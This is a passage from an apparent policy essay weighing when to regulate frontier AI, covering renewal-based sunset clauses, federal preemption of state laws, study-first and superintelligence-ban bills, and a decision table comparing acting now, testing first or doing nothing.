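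This partly answers Karnofsky. The power lapses unless the government renews it, so it ends if the government loses interest or can't defend its decision. But justified orders can lapse too. Keeping a 90-day order in force for about a year takes three renewals. If each renewal of a justified order has a 90% chance of succeeding, about 27% of justified orders will lapse before the year is out. Short expiry dates therefore suit dangers that pass quickly or that companies can fix. For a lasting danger, the government needs an ordinary rule, which it can review less often.

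An end date also offers less protection when AI is changing fast. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June proposal to override state laws on AI development for three years. The states would then get their powers back, but if the value of using those powers halved every year, only an eighth would be left.

Overriding state laws also removes a source of evidence, because states that try different rules can learn from one another. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called a different bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. One clause that closes off other options can make an otherwise beneficial bill harmful on net. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three late-2026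 proposals overrides stronger state laws.

Congress could also study advanced AI before regulating it. A 2025 Senate bill (text on congress.wiki) would set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI and give officials 360 days to recommend permanent oversight based on the results. If q for immediate regulation is 40%, r is 1 and the value of acting halves every year, waiting that long is worthwhile only if the programme has at least an 80% chance of correctly showing whether the regulation would help or harm. Studying first is more worthwhile if the programme also reduces some risks while it runs.

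A permanent ban on a technology can be easier to reverse than the technology's creation. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September proposal to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Congress could repeal the ban if it proved to be a mistake, but people might not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligent system. The ban could still do lasting harm if it pushed development to countries that take less care, or if the new department used its powers badly and proved hard to abolish.

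### A decision table

A funder or regulator can compare three choices: start now, test first and start only after a good result, or do nothing. With B at 100 and the test equally accurate on good and bad projects, their values are

start now = 100[(1 − q) − qr(1 − v)]

test first = 100(1 − d)[(1 − q)a − qr(1 − a)(1 − v)]

do nothing = 0.

The table uses r = 1. For any other r, the decision-maker can use the formulas directly. To finish the calculation, the decision-maker subtracts the price of the test from the second figure and compares the best result with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Anyone with only ranges for the inputs should try both ends of each range. If the best choice stays the same, there is no need to narrow the ranges.

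| Probability of harm (q) | Share of harm that people can undo (v) | Value lost by waiting (d) | Test accuracy (a) | Start now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 80 | 72 | Start now |
| 40% | 0% | 10% | 70% | 20 | 27 | Test first |
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 70% | 20 | 15 | Start now |
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 20 | 25 | Test first |
| 40% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 52 | 48 | Start now |
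| 60% | 0% | 50% | 70% | −20 | 5 | Test first |
| 60% | 0% | Any | 60% | −20 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 60% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 28 | 31 | Test first |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 28 | 17 | Start now |
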